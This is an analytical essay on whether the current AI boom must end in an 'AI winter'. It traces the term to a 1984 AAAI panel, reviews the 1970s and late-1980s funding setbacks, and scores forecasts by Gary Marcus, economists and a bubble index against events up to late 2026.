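# The argument that today's AI boom must end in an AI winter

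## What the argument says and where the term "AI winter" comes from

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and interest in it fall sharply. In an AI boom the opposite happens: money, attention and promises all rise fast. The present boom began in the 2010s and grew much larger after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Some commentators expect it to end the way they believe earlier AI booms ended. Their reasoning usually comes down to four steps:

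1. Earlier AI booms ended in AI winters.
2. They ended that way because promises outran results and the people paying lost patience.
3. Today's boom resembles the earlier ones in the respects that matter.
4. Today's boom will therefore end in an AI winter.

Each step needs its own kind of evidence. Step 1 can be checked against records of research budgets, company failures, and the numbers of researchers and students. Nobody seriously disputes the collapse of the late 1980s. But the historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the winter that popular accounts place in the 1970s never happened, which would leave the late 1980s as the only case in the pattern.

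Step 2 is a claim about causes, so budget tables alone cannot settle it. Testing it requires documents and testimony showing why particular funders stopped paying, and a check on other possible causes, such as a general budget squeeze or a cheaper rival product. Step 3 requires facts about who pays for AI today, what they get for it, and how well the systems work. It also depends on step 2, because a similarity between the two booms matters only if the shared feature helped cause the first collapse. For example, both booms relied on specialized computers, but this is no basis for predicting another collapse until someone shows how those computers contributed to the first.

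Step 4 is a weak inference if it is meant to establish certainty, because one or two past cases can support "may well" but hardly "must". Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, accepts both of the traditional winters and blames the second largely on researchers who let excitement override careful analysis, so he grants most of the first two steps. He still lists three ways a boom can end. In "disillusionment", research money dries up, companies shut down pilot projects and researchers avoid the word AI. In "realism", the enthusiasm fades slowly as people learn what the technology is good for. In "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations, as the internet did after the hype of the late 1990s. Senator hopes for something like realism and calls explosion "not inconceivable" for today's systems.

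### The technologies behind the booms

The earlier booms were based on different technologies from the present one. In symbolic AI, the dominant approach until the 1990s, people write facts and rules for the machine to reason with. Its commercial form was the expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. In *The State of the Art*, George Johnson (1984) quotes a rule from Mycin, a program for diagnosing infections: if a patient has a certain type of blood infection, the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the suspected entry point is the gut, there is "suggestive evidence" for a particular bacterium. A few hundred such rules could produce a respectable diagnosis, though Mycin contained no model of the human body. Many companies ran their expert systems on Lisp machines, expensive workstations built for Lisp, the main AI programming language of the time.

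The present boom is based on deep learning. Engineers train many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, and the networks learn patterns instead of following rules that people wrote. Today's chatbots and agents run on large language models, which are deep-learning systems trained on vast amounts of text. Senator counted the papers at one leading AI conference whose titles mention such models and found one in 2022 and 264 in 2025.

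### Three events under one name

People who predict an AI winter may mean any of three events. One is a bubble bursting, when share prices or investment fall after rising well above what later earnings justify. Another is a cut in research funding. The third is a technical stall, a period in which AI systems stop gaining useful abilities. People often confuse these events.

A hypothetical small country has one listed AI company, one public research fund and one yearly test of the share of insurance claims that the best available system can settle correctly without human help. Investors value the company at $100 billion because they expect profits of $5 billion a year. Over two years, profits reach only $1 billion a year and the bubble bursts, with the shares losing four fifths of their value. But in the same period the research fund pays out as before, and the test score rises from 40 to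 55 percent.

Suppose instead that the shares hold steady, and a new government halves the research fund to pay for flood defenses. University researchers lose their posts, while the company funds itself from sales and keeps improving its system. Or suppose nobody loses any money, but the score stays at 55 percent for five years. The company goes on selling a product that customers find worth the price, and the fund doubles its grants, hoping to restart progress.

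Of these, only the halved research fund resembles an AI winter, and even then private funding and general interest would also have to fall and stay low for years. One of these events can cause another. A company whose shares have collapsed may close its laboratory, and a long stall may persuade a ministry to spend its money elsewhere. But each of those links needs its own evidence. Showing that AI shares are overpriced does not establish that AI research is about to lose its funding, still less that the systems will stop improving.

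### The 1984 panel

The term "AI winter" was first recorded during an AI boom. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's scholarly society in the United States, held its 1984 conference in Austin, Texas. Its first conference, four years earlier, had drawn about 800 people, most of them serious researchers and students. According to Johnson, who wrote a detailed account of the Austin meeting, more than 3,000 people attended, two thirds of them from outside universities. The association handed out bumper stickers reading "AI: It's for Real", and one company claimed in its brochure that it had "built a better brain".

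Governments were also funding AI. In 1983 DARPA, the US defense research agency, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative. According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, the agency sold the program to Congress by promising direct military uses and picked self-driving vehicles as a test case. Japan had its own state-backed effort, the Fifth Generation project.

The closing session in Austin was titled "The Dark Ages of AI: Can We Avoid Them or Survive Them?", and *AI Magazine* printed the transcript the following year as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Drew McDermott of Yale University opened the session by describing a "deep unease" among researchers who had spent more than a few years in the field. He then sketched a worst case five years ahead. In it, Strategic Computing collapses because the autonomous vehicles do not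 work. The Fifth Generation project makes no progress, and the Japanese government gets out of computing. Every startup fails, and Texas Instruments, the oil-services firm Schlumberger and the other large companies lose interest. Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects.

McDermott said some people called this condition the "AI Winter". The phrase was a play on "nuclear winter", the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war, and McDermott reported that someone had asked him whether "nuclear winter" meant a cutoff of funding for nuclear weapons. So the term was already in use, at least as a joke. "I don't think this scenario is very likely to happen," he told the audience, and he thought even a milder version unlikely. He raised the scenario to get researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public.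 By the end of the decade, in Haigh's judgment, events were following the worst case just as McDermott had described it.

Roger Schank, also of Yale and himself the founder of an AI company, was gloomier. He said large companies were all setting up AI groups, but there were too few trained people to staff them, so the groups hired people who had read a book on the subject. He expected these groups to produce less than their employers hoped, and the company presidents to complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense, bypassing the agency's AI program managers. The complaints would matter because, he thought, big business helped decide what was "in" and what was "out" in government.

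In this account, delay alone could bring on a winter, even if the technology eventually worked. Schank allowed that AI might be capable of what the companies wanted, and that their people might even be good, but he said the work could take more years than anyone had expected. The argument does depend on disappointed customers being able to influence the few officials who fund the science. Anyone applying it to the present would have to identify who fills the role of those officials today.

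Schank, who was on the same panel as McDermott, had a second worry. An official from the research agency had told him that it had more money for science than scientists to spend it on. Researchers were leaving for startups, and newcomers were starting to believe that a doctorate meant building one more expert system. If nobody did the hard science, Schank said, the field would be in the "dark ages". He was describing a technical stall during a funding boom, which is close to the reverse of McDermott's worst case.

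The other speakers were calmer. Ron Ohlander, who represented DARPA, added three scenarios to McDermott's: growth continues unabated, the industry goes through a shakeout and realignment, or disillusionment sends the field back to where it had been four or five years earlier. He thought the shakeout was most likely. He expected trouble soon among the makers of AI machines and the expert-system companies, but with enough successes elsewhere to hold people's interest and with government funding steady or rising. He was right about the companies but too hopeful about government funding. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University thought there might be an "AI dusk", in which the bubble shrinks and becomes less fragile.

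The most direct challenge to the argument came from John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon University, who shared a surname with the chairman and had built one of the best-known expert systems. He doubted that disappointed people withdraw their support. People might overrate what AI systems can do, how easily a beginner can build one, how often such projects succeed, or how seldom a finished system makes mistakes. In each case, he concluded, a disappointed customer would become better informed, and people would try again as long as some fraction of the projects proved useful. A member of the audience objected that the companies with the most money to spend were the ones sending staff to a one-day tutorial, and that they did expect a great deal. This exchange bears directly on step 2 of the four-step argument, which assumes that a field loses funding when its promises are broken.

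### What later accounts added

Many retellings of this episode attribute the warning to other people. AIWS's *This week in The History of AI* credits Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank with warning of "a second AI winter" in 1984. Umbrello's encyclopedia entry *AI Winter* (2021) and a 2014 copy of Wikipedia's article *AI winter* also name them as the researchers who spoke of a coming winter. Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was not on the panel. The transcript mentions him once, when the journalist Mitchell Waldrop refers to a seminar they had both attended that week. Minsky was in Austin, but Johnson places him in a tutorial, explaining his theory of mind to an audience from industry. Schank did give a warning, but the transcript records him speaking of "doomsday" and "dark ages", not an "AI winter".

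The word "second" matters more than the slip over names, because it implies that the panelists had lived through one winter and saw another coming, which would support step 1. No speaker in the transcript mentions an earlier AI winter. The closest anyone comes is a question from the audience about DARPA's research on speech understanding, which ran from 1970 to 1975, came to be seen as a failure and was then severely cut. Ohlander answered that the agency had sacrificed the program to newer interests and that "the bulk of the AI program stayed intact". He had not been there at the time and was relying on what colleagues had told him, so his answer is not conclusive. Chandrasekaran brought up another old disappointment, automatic translation, but only to say that the comparison did not hold, since that work had rested on too few ideas.

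Schank had been in the field for twenty years and the session was about how AI might lose its support, so an earlier winter would have been the obvious thing to bring up, though silence at one panel does not prove that the 1970s were good years. In an interview summarized in TWiT's *Why "Artificial Intelligence" Is Mostly a Marketing Term*, Haigh traces the idea of an earlier winter to accounts from the 1990s, especially by MIT insiders, that relabeled the late 1970s as a time of general retrenchment. He says the losses had fallen mainly on a handful of elite laboratories. Garvey (2018) makes a related complaint in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, that AI insiders and developers have written most of the field's history.

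The other common addition is a "chain reaction". In the 2014 Wikipedia text, pessimism among AI researchers spreads to the press, a severe funding cut follows, and serious research ends. Umbrello credits this "domino effect" to Daniel Crevier, an AI researcher who published a history of the field in 1993. The chain reaction does not appear in the transcript. Some speakers complained about sensational journalism, and one audience member thought it could feed a cycle of boom and bust, at least in the public mind. But Schank, whose mechanism comes closest to a chain, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and began his sequence with disappointed customers.

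The early signs of a winter differ between the two versions. In the domino account, researchers would become pessimistic and press coverage would turn negative. In Schank's, researchers and the press could stay enthusiastic while trouble built up in delayed projects at the companies that had bought AI.

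## What caused the setbacks of the 1970s and the collapse of the late 1980s

Accounts of an AI winter in the 1970s are usually based on three government actions: an American report on machine translation in 1966, a British report on AI in 1973, and an American law restricting military research. Poor results explain much of the damage to machine translation. In Britain, both poor results and a dispute over one laboratory contributed. The American law resulted from the Vietnam War, not from anything AI researchers had done.

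### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In the 1950s and early 1960s, the US Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA paid for research on translating Russian documents by computer. In 1964 they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. In its report, ALPAC (1966) defined machine translation as producing useful text without a human translating or editing it. The committee concluded that nobody had managed this for general scientific writing or was about to do so.

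ALPAC had test results showing that people reading raw machine translations in physics were 21 percent slower than people reading human translations and understood 29 percent less. Human editors could repair the output, but the Georgetown University project had found in 1962, after eight years of work, that this took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. ALPAC also reprinted sentences from a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown and IBM, such as "TNT is produced from coal", that were more readable than anything the newest systems produced from real articles. The 1954 program had translated only simple, selected sentences, and the committee called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

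The case against machine translation was that its quality was poor and the government had little need for it. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, notes that one federal service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee wrote that it might have taken a different view if the need had been pressing.

Hutchins holds that the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years. He also shows that the decline had begun earlier. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had closed in 1962, and Georgetown had received no money after 1963. The University of Texas kept its project going until 1975, and research continued in Canada, France and Germany, according to Hutchins (2014). ALPAC is therefore a case of funders leaving after broken promises, but it concerned only one application and came eight years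 before 1974, the usual start date for the "first AI winter". Pierce himself urged the National Science Foundation to support the wider study of language by computer.

### The Lighthill report

In Britain the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to survey AI. He charged the council for thirty-nine days' work. The council published his survey with comments by four other scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

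Lighthill sorted AI into advanced automation, computer models of the brain, and a "bridge" between them that was mostly building robots. He thought automation and brain modeling had made respectable progress, though less than researchers had hoped. The robot work had gone so badly, in his view, that he doubted whether AI was a coherent field. He could also compare the results with researchers' promises, as respected scientists were still writing to him in 1972 that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with knowledge on a human scale.

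This may not be a clean example of step 2, in which funders lose patience with inflated promises, because sources disagree about why the council commissioned the report. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the council did so specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI center in the country. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* says the report was meant to help the council decide on grant requests. The historian Agar (2020), who worked from Lighthill's papers, takes a position between the two in *What is science for?*. He finds that the council gave Lighthill a "preliminary steer", but that the criticisms also followed from Lighthill's lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems.

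Some of the reasons for wanting Michie's laboratory cut back were local. Bushell's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes friction at Edinburgh over administrative duties and access to computers, and a council worried about the cost of the American machines that British AI researchers wanted. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, one of the department's senior scientists, sided with Lighthill. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish because it let the university move Michie "to the sidelines". Lighthill had an interest in defending his own report, but the letter does suggest that personalities mattered.

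Bushell says that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. A later editor's note to the *Lighthill Report* describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade, until a 1982 review led to new spending under the government's Alvey Programme.

### The law on military research

ARPA, later renamed DARPA, reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. It funded trusted groups without formal competition and without requiring specific products. Congress then required defense research to serve military needs. Haigh dates this restriction to 1973 and does not name the act. Congress had attached a better-known measure, the Mansfield Amendment, to a defense authorization act in 1969. It covered the whole Defense Department, and Congress loosened its wording the following year.

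The 1969 act first imposed the general restriction, and the separate 1973 ban on ARPA is less certain. Popular accounts say Lighthill's criticisms spread across the Atlantic, but a 1969 law cannot have been a response to a 1973 report. Whichever date is right, Congress was worried that the military had too much power over university research, in physics or oceanography as much as in AI. ARPA's money came with more conditions afterwards, but this was a change in the terms of American science funding and is weak evidence of how funders react to failed AI projects.

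### Whether the 1970s were a winter

Haigh's case against a first winter rests mainly on the growth of SIGART, the special interest group for AI within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society of computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, near the end of the supposed winter, it had 3,500, or one in eleven ACM members. The ACM grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English-language books. Haigh suggests that members of the few elite laboratories that did suffer went on to write the memoirs and give the keynote speeches.

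One objection is that membership does not measure funding, since joining a society costs little and a researcher who has lost a grant can remain a member. Haigh's own account strengthens this objection, because he says most of ARPA's AI money went to MIT and Stanford. If those two universities received much of the world's AI funding, a cut there could have lowered the total sharply while the number of people in the field tripled. Against this, Ohlander recalled at the 1984 panel that most of ARPA's AI program had survived, though his account was secondhand. Settling the question would require yearly totals of AI grants for each country.

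Whatever those totals would show, a winter also requires a fall in interest, and interest in AI rose in the 1970s. Haigh is therefore right that there was no general winter, even if Britain had something close to one.

### Expert systems and the machines that ran them

The 1980s boom began with expert systems, which seemed to work. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote down candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and went back to the specialist. The showpiece was XCON, which John McDermott designed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) to turn customers' orders for VAX computers into detailed configurations for the factory. According to Haigh's column on the 1980s in Communications of the ACM, the first version had 480 rules, and nearly every textbook credited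 XCON with shortening deliveries by months. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

The rules needed constant upkeep. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. This was probably still a bargain for DEC, since even at $200,000 a year each they would have cost less than $12 million. But few companies had a problem as expensive as DEC's. Companies that had bought expert systems also had to hire new experts to maintain them, and a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages.

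Two firms that came out of MIT sold Lisp machines with custom processors. They suffered when expert systems stopped selling, but also because ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems could run Lisp well enough for much less money by the late 1980s. Even satisfied users of AI software then had little reason to buy a special machine, so the firms' failure is weak evidence that AI had disappointed its customers.

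Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both started as bold ideas that many people thought impractical. Academic and industrial laboratories built impressive prototypes of both, and startups with close ties to universities sold them. Databases became standard in business and made Oracle one of the world's most successful companies, whereas the market for expert-system software collapsed. An observer in the early 1980s who looked only at the excitement and the unproven claims could not have told the two apart. Haigh attributes their different outcomes to whether an ordinary company could run the product without a staff of rare specialists.

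### The government programs

Public money had also inflated the boom. One aim of Japan's Fifth Generation project was to build computers that people could address in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a founder of three expert-system companies, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the U.S. government paid for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems. Britain and the European Community started their own programs. The Japanese project ran until 1992 and never produced the commercial lead Feigenbaum had feared.

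DARPA based its Strategic Computing Initiative on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved. Speech recognition went well, but other projects disappointed, and at the end of 1987 the agency gave up its flagship attempt to build an autonomous land vehicle. Haigh also mentions Reagan-era budget cuts and a decision by DARPA's leaders to move computer research towards high-performance numerical computing. Poor results clearly contributed to the loss of money here, which fits step 2 of the argument, though it is hard to know how much the agency would have cut in a better budget year.

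According to *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, investors stopped funding AI startups after the collapse, and grants became harder to get. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 until about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Haigh cautions that the decline was not worldwide, since AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. If the failure of expert systems had been enough to cause a winter by itself, Korean funders would probably have retreated too.

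Technical progress continued during the winter. IBM researchers, who did not call their work AI, trained statistical models on large amounts of text. In the late 1980s they extended these models from speech recognition to translation, a task ALPAC had found hopeless. Bell Labs taught neural networks to read handwritten digits, and by 1996 commercial check-reading machines were using these networks.

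### Search that grew too fast and tasks that were too small

Lighthill singled out one technical cause for the disappointments he surveyed, the "combinatorial explosion". A symbolic program often solves a problem by searching through possible sequences of steps. If it has *b* choices at each step and looks *d* steps ahead, there are *b*<sup>*d*</sup> sequences. With ten choices, five steps give 100,000 sequences and ten steps give 10 billion, so a computer a hundred times faster can search only two steps further. A chess game has about 80 turns, with about 35 moves available at each, and *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) puts the number of sequences at about 10<sup>123</sup>. The standard method of skipping moves that cannot affect the result still leaves about 10<sup>61</sup> in the best case.

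Researchers kept their searches manageable by limiting programs to small, simplified worlds. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 thesis at MIT, answered typed questions about colored blocks on a simulated table, fluently enough that it appeared in textbooks for decades. Lighthill admired SHRDLU but commented, as Agar records, that "One swallow does not make a summer". Winograd later admitted that the program's famous dialogue was carefully scripted and that SHRDLU was never robust, even within its world of blocks.

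Lighthill had also noticed that automation programs succeeded only when their designers put in a lot of detailed knowledge about one narrow subject. Expert-system companies later built their business on this approach. The detailed knowledge kept the searches small, but people had to write and maintain it by hand.

Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar try to formalize such weaknesses. They distinguish limits on what a system can represent, on the computing needed to find a solution, and on the data needed to trust it. They say an approach is in a "winter regime" when at least two of these limits bind at once under realistic budgets. Their simplest example is the perceptron, an early neural network with one layer of adjustable weights. With two inputs, each 0 or 1, it outputs yes when *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *b* is positive. Suppose it should output yes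 only when exactly one input is 1. Then *b* cannot be positive, while *w*<sub>1</sub> + *b* and *w*<sub>2</sub> + *b* must both be positive. Adding the last two gives *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + 2*b* > 0, so *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + *b* is greater than −*b* and therefore positive. Any weights that give the right output in the other three cases therefore make the perceptron wrongly output yes when both inputs are 1.

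The two authors prove no new limits, and they write that the theorems "did not by themselves cause the winters". They call this kind of fragility necessary for a collapse like the historical ones, but not sufficient. Even "necessary" seems a lot to infer from two episodes, and they take the 1970s winter as given, though it is disputed. Many of the results they use also concern neural networks, while funding in the 1980s went mostly to symbolic AI. The limits on search were the same in 1983, when funding was plentiful, as in 1987, so they help explain why the promises failed but not why the cuts came when they did.

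Haigh offers a more institutional one for AI's first few decades. He gives three reasons why the field was so vulnerable to the whims of government agencies:

- A handful of well-connected laboratories did most of the early work, and they depended on very few funders.
- The research needed large and expensive computers.
- It had not produced technology with clear commercial potential, which might have attracted other sponsors.

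He thinks the lack of a commercial product was perhaps the most important cause. Expert systems supplied one for a while, and private investors put money in, but they pulled out when sales slumped.

### How little one or two cases prove

If past AI booms are a fair guide to the next one, a traditional way to estimate the probability that it will end in an AI winter is Laplace's rule of succession. If *s* of *n* past booms ended in a winter, the rule gives a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The answer depends on which booms one counts, and someone who thinks winters are rare can start from a different assumption, shown in the last column.

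| Booms counted | Ended in winter | Laplace's rule | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% | 10% |
| 1980s only, following Haigh | 1 of 1 | 67% | 18% |
| 1980s, and the 2010s as a boom without a winter | 1 of 2 | 50% | 17% |
| Both traditional winters | 2 of 2 | 75% | 25% |

Counting the 2010s as a separate boom is debatable, because the deep-learning boom of that decade continued into the present one and may be its first half. A boom that hasn't ended is not evidence for or against the claim that AI booms must end in winters.

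Laplace's rule starts by treating every winter rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary booms to the record, one that ended in a winter and one that did not. Since the record has only two real booms, half of the cases are then imaginary. The last column instead adds ten imaginary booms, one of which ended in a winter. The formula becomes (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 10), and the estimate falls from 75 percent to 25. With so few real cases, the estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption. Even under Laplace's assumption, which favors a higher winter rate, it would take eighteen booms, all ending in winters, to reach 95 percent.

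The rule also treats booms as interchangeable, which assumes step 3 of the argument, that today's boom resembles the earlier ones in the respects that matter. The formula does not include who is paying for AI or whether the systems work, so it would give 75 percent whether customers were paying for everything or had never bought anything.

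## Who predicts a new winter and how the forecasts have fared

Few of the people cited as predicting an AI winter argue from past booms, and many do not predict a winter at all. Some expect AI share prices to collapse, while others expect large language models to stop improving or to fall short of human-level intelligence. Only a small group expects a winter like that of the late 1980s.

### Forecasts based on the cycle

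In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, described the cycle of AI booms and winters. She traced the overconfidence of each boom to mistaken ideas about intelligence, such as the belief that success at a narrow task is a first step towards general intelligence. Her account helps explain why researchers promise too much, but it doesn't explain why funders sometimes forgive them or give a date for the next winter.

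In a 2024 essay for The Conversation, the philosopher Danielle Williams compared today's claims about AI with newspaper coverage of the perceptron in 1958. The promises sound alike, but databases also attracted bold claims, as Haigh pointed out, and the database market thrived.

Two other researchers came closer to making a forecast. Filip Piekniewski, who works on computer vision, wrote in May 2018 that an AI winter was well on its way, and pointed to the slow progress of self-driving cars. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory, warned in January 2024 that another winter might be just around the corner. Piekniewski's forecast has fared badly, since the largest AI boom so far came after it. Brooks said only that a winter might be near, and nearly three years later it has not arrived, though the fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 could turn out to be its beginning.

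### Gary Marcus on winters and walls

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has a much longer record of forecasts. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) called another AI winter one of the biggest risks of overhyping AI. He cited as precedent the 1970s winter after the Lighthill report, a winter Haigh disputes. Marcus worried that prominent people were promising automation that machines could not deliver, and that executives investing heavily would be disappointed. Facebook had already reduced M, a general-purpose assistant it launched in 2015, to a few jobs such as calendar entries. If driverless cars disappointed too, he wrote, the whole field could face "a sharp downturn, both in popularity and funding".

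Driverless taxis did arrive years later than their makers had promised, but the predicted downturn never came. Investors put more money into AI, much of it into language models, which had little to do with cars. This counts against step 2 of the four-step argument, at least as a general rule, because one heavily promoted product can evidently fall short without causing a decline in the rest of the field.

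In 2018, Marcus's "own largest fear", greater than his fear of a funding collapse, was that researchers would concentrate on one family of easy but limited models and neglect riskier ideas that might lead further. Schank had voiced a similar worry on the 1984 panel.

The 2018 paper also suggested that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". It gave ten reasons, including that the networks needed huge amounts of data and often failed on cases unlike their training examples. In a 1997 experiment, Marcus had trained small networks to copy even numbers, but they could not copy odd ones. When given 15, for example, a network would answer 14.

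Marcus returned to the theme in 2022 with the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which prominent people in the industry mocked. In Fortune (2025), he recalled Yann LeCun of Meta joking that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either. By then Marcus thought events were starting to support his view, because investors and others had begun to say in late 2024 that adding data and computing power was bringing smaller gains.

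If the "wall" means a technical stall, the forecast was wrong. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best AI score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent by September 2026. Marcus can reply that he meant scaling alone, and that companies also changed their methods. Models now learn by trial and error with rewards, and they use more computation on each question. This narrower claim is harder to judge, although Todd lists pretraining, the original scaling method, among the four sources of progress that have kept working.

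### Gary Marcus on money

Since August 2023 Marcus has mostly written about finance. That month he asked whether generative AI (systems that produce text or images) might turn out to be a "dud". In a follow-up he argued that every company was training similar models on similar data, so none would have a "moat", a lasting technical advantage over its competitors. He therefore expected OpenAI to lose its lead, price wars to follow, and profits to be hard to make.

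Much of this forecast has held up. Anthropic had become the largest AI company by revenue by September 2026, and prices have fallen. But Todd reports that the industry's two leading companies passed $100 billion in annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) by July 2026, so "dud" fits less well. That part of the forecast looks right only if success means steady profits, not just paying customers.

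Marcus's clearest miss came the following year. He had predicted in a WIRED essay that the generative AI bubble would collapse in 2025. He then wrote in *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent* that he had got the year wrong, and that the collapse was "days or weeks from now, not months" and would probably come before the end of 2024. The bubble did not collapse in either year.

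Marcus counts sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. His summary of that year includes several things that did not happen, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with the full range of human abilities) and language models becoming reliable. Predictions that something dramatic will not happen within a year usually come true, so the score is better evidence of his caution on AGI than of his ability to time a crash.

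Marcus's forecasts for 2026 were riskier. He expected AI to become an issue in the American midterm elections and 2025 to be remembered as the year of the "peak bubble". He added that valuations "may go up before they fall", which makes the forecast much harder to refute, because prices could rise all through 2026 without contradicting it. They did rise for some companies. In *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?*, Marcus (2026) recalls that in May 2026 people were discussing stock-market listings at a trillion dollars for OpenAI and two trillion for Anthropic. His timing was good for Oracle, a software company that builds data centers for OpenAI. Oracle's shares fell by about 61 percent between September 2025 and November 2026.

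When AI shares dropped in November 2026, Marcus wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) that the numbers looked like a bubble popping. He admitted that the high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer" than he expected. Three days later, he concluded in *Game over, man?* (2026) that it "pretty much looks like game over for the current AI bubble".

| Made | Forecast | Record by early December 2026 |
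|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Disappointing driverless cars could bring a downturn for all of AI | The cars were late, but no downturn followed |
| 2018 and 2022 | Deep learning is near or at a wall | Wrong as a forecast of a technical stall |
| 2023 | OpenAI loses its lead, price wars break out, profits are scarce | Largely right |
| 2024 | The bubble collapses within weeks, probably by the end of the year | Wrong |
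| For 2026 | No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Holding, with a year to run |
| For 2026 | 2025 will be known as the peak of the bubble | Right for Oracle, wrong for the leading AI developers |
| For 2026 | AI becomes a midterm election issue | Right, if Marcus is correct that the result hurt AI companies |
| November 2026 | The bubble has popped | Too early to score |

Both November posts argue that the developers cannot make steady profits and that Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, had been propping up its own customers through circular financing, in which suppliers invest in customers who spend the money on the suppliers' products. Neither post appeals to past AI winters, so doubts about the 1970s do not weaken the argument. Stan (2026), in *Marcus warns OpenAI IPO could sink AI supply chain*, reports a related warning from June that trouble with OpenAI's stock-market listing would spread to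 Nvidia, Oracle and the data-center company CoreWeave.

Marcus also does not expect the technology to disappear, and the 2024 post says that generative AI will survive the crash. *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, his essay for ChatGPT's third anniversary, lists among his "core beliefs" that AGI is achievable and that language models have their uses but will not get there. He hopes for hybrids of neural networks and symbolic AI, and predicted that work on such alternatives would grow in 2026. He also takes seriously the idea that AI could become a trillion-dollar annual market. He is forecasting a burst bubble followed by a change of method, rather than an AI winter.

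### Economists and investors

The economists and investors who warn about AI mostly argue from past financial bubbles, which are far more numerous than past AI booms. The investor and columnist Sharma (2026), in *The four 'O's that shape a bubble*, checks for overvaluation, over-ownership, over-investment and over-leverage. On overvaluation, he says inflation-adjusted prices rose tenfold over 10 to 15 years in major bubbles since the 1970s, and that American technology shares had recently done the same. None of the four tests measures whether the technology works. Investors can overpay for a railway or a website that is useful, so Sharma's tests are little help in predicting a technical stall.

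In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, the economist Krugman (2026) says he is less confident in diagnosing a bubble now than he was with American housing in 2005, because AI is a radically new technology and historical patterns may not apply. He adds that "they probably will". His claim, too, is about share prices.

Opinions have also shifted quickly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'70% chance' we're already in an AI bubble*, reports that Owen Lamont of the investment firm Acadian answered "not yet" in January but put the chance of a bubble at 70 percent in November, partly because well-informed investors were getting out of stocks. His estimate is useful because it has a number and a date, and because he changed it when the evidence changed.

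Being right about a bubble too early can be expensive. CEIBS's *AI Bubble*, a guide for investors from a business school in Shanghai, gives the example of Julian Robertson, who recognized the technology bubble of the late 1990s but closed his fund just before it burst. Michael Burry, who foresaw the subprime mortgage collapse of 2007, had deep paper losses before it happened. Both men understood what was wrong with the market but did not know when it would turn.

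### A bubble index from *The Economist*

Marco Grotteria of London Business School and Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of the University of Cambridge estimate a 97 percent probability that AI was in a financial bubble in September 2026.

Wilkins describes the method in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (2026). The researchers used a large language model to pick out, from about 796,000 articles in *The Economist*, some 468,000 that discussed financial markets substantially. They scored each article on several measures, including how intense its talk of speculation was, and fed the scores into three statistical models that weighted them differently. For comparison, they had a list of 22 bubbles in ten countries, from the railway mania of the 1840s to the housing boom before 2008, according to Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent*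 (2026).

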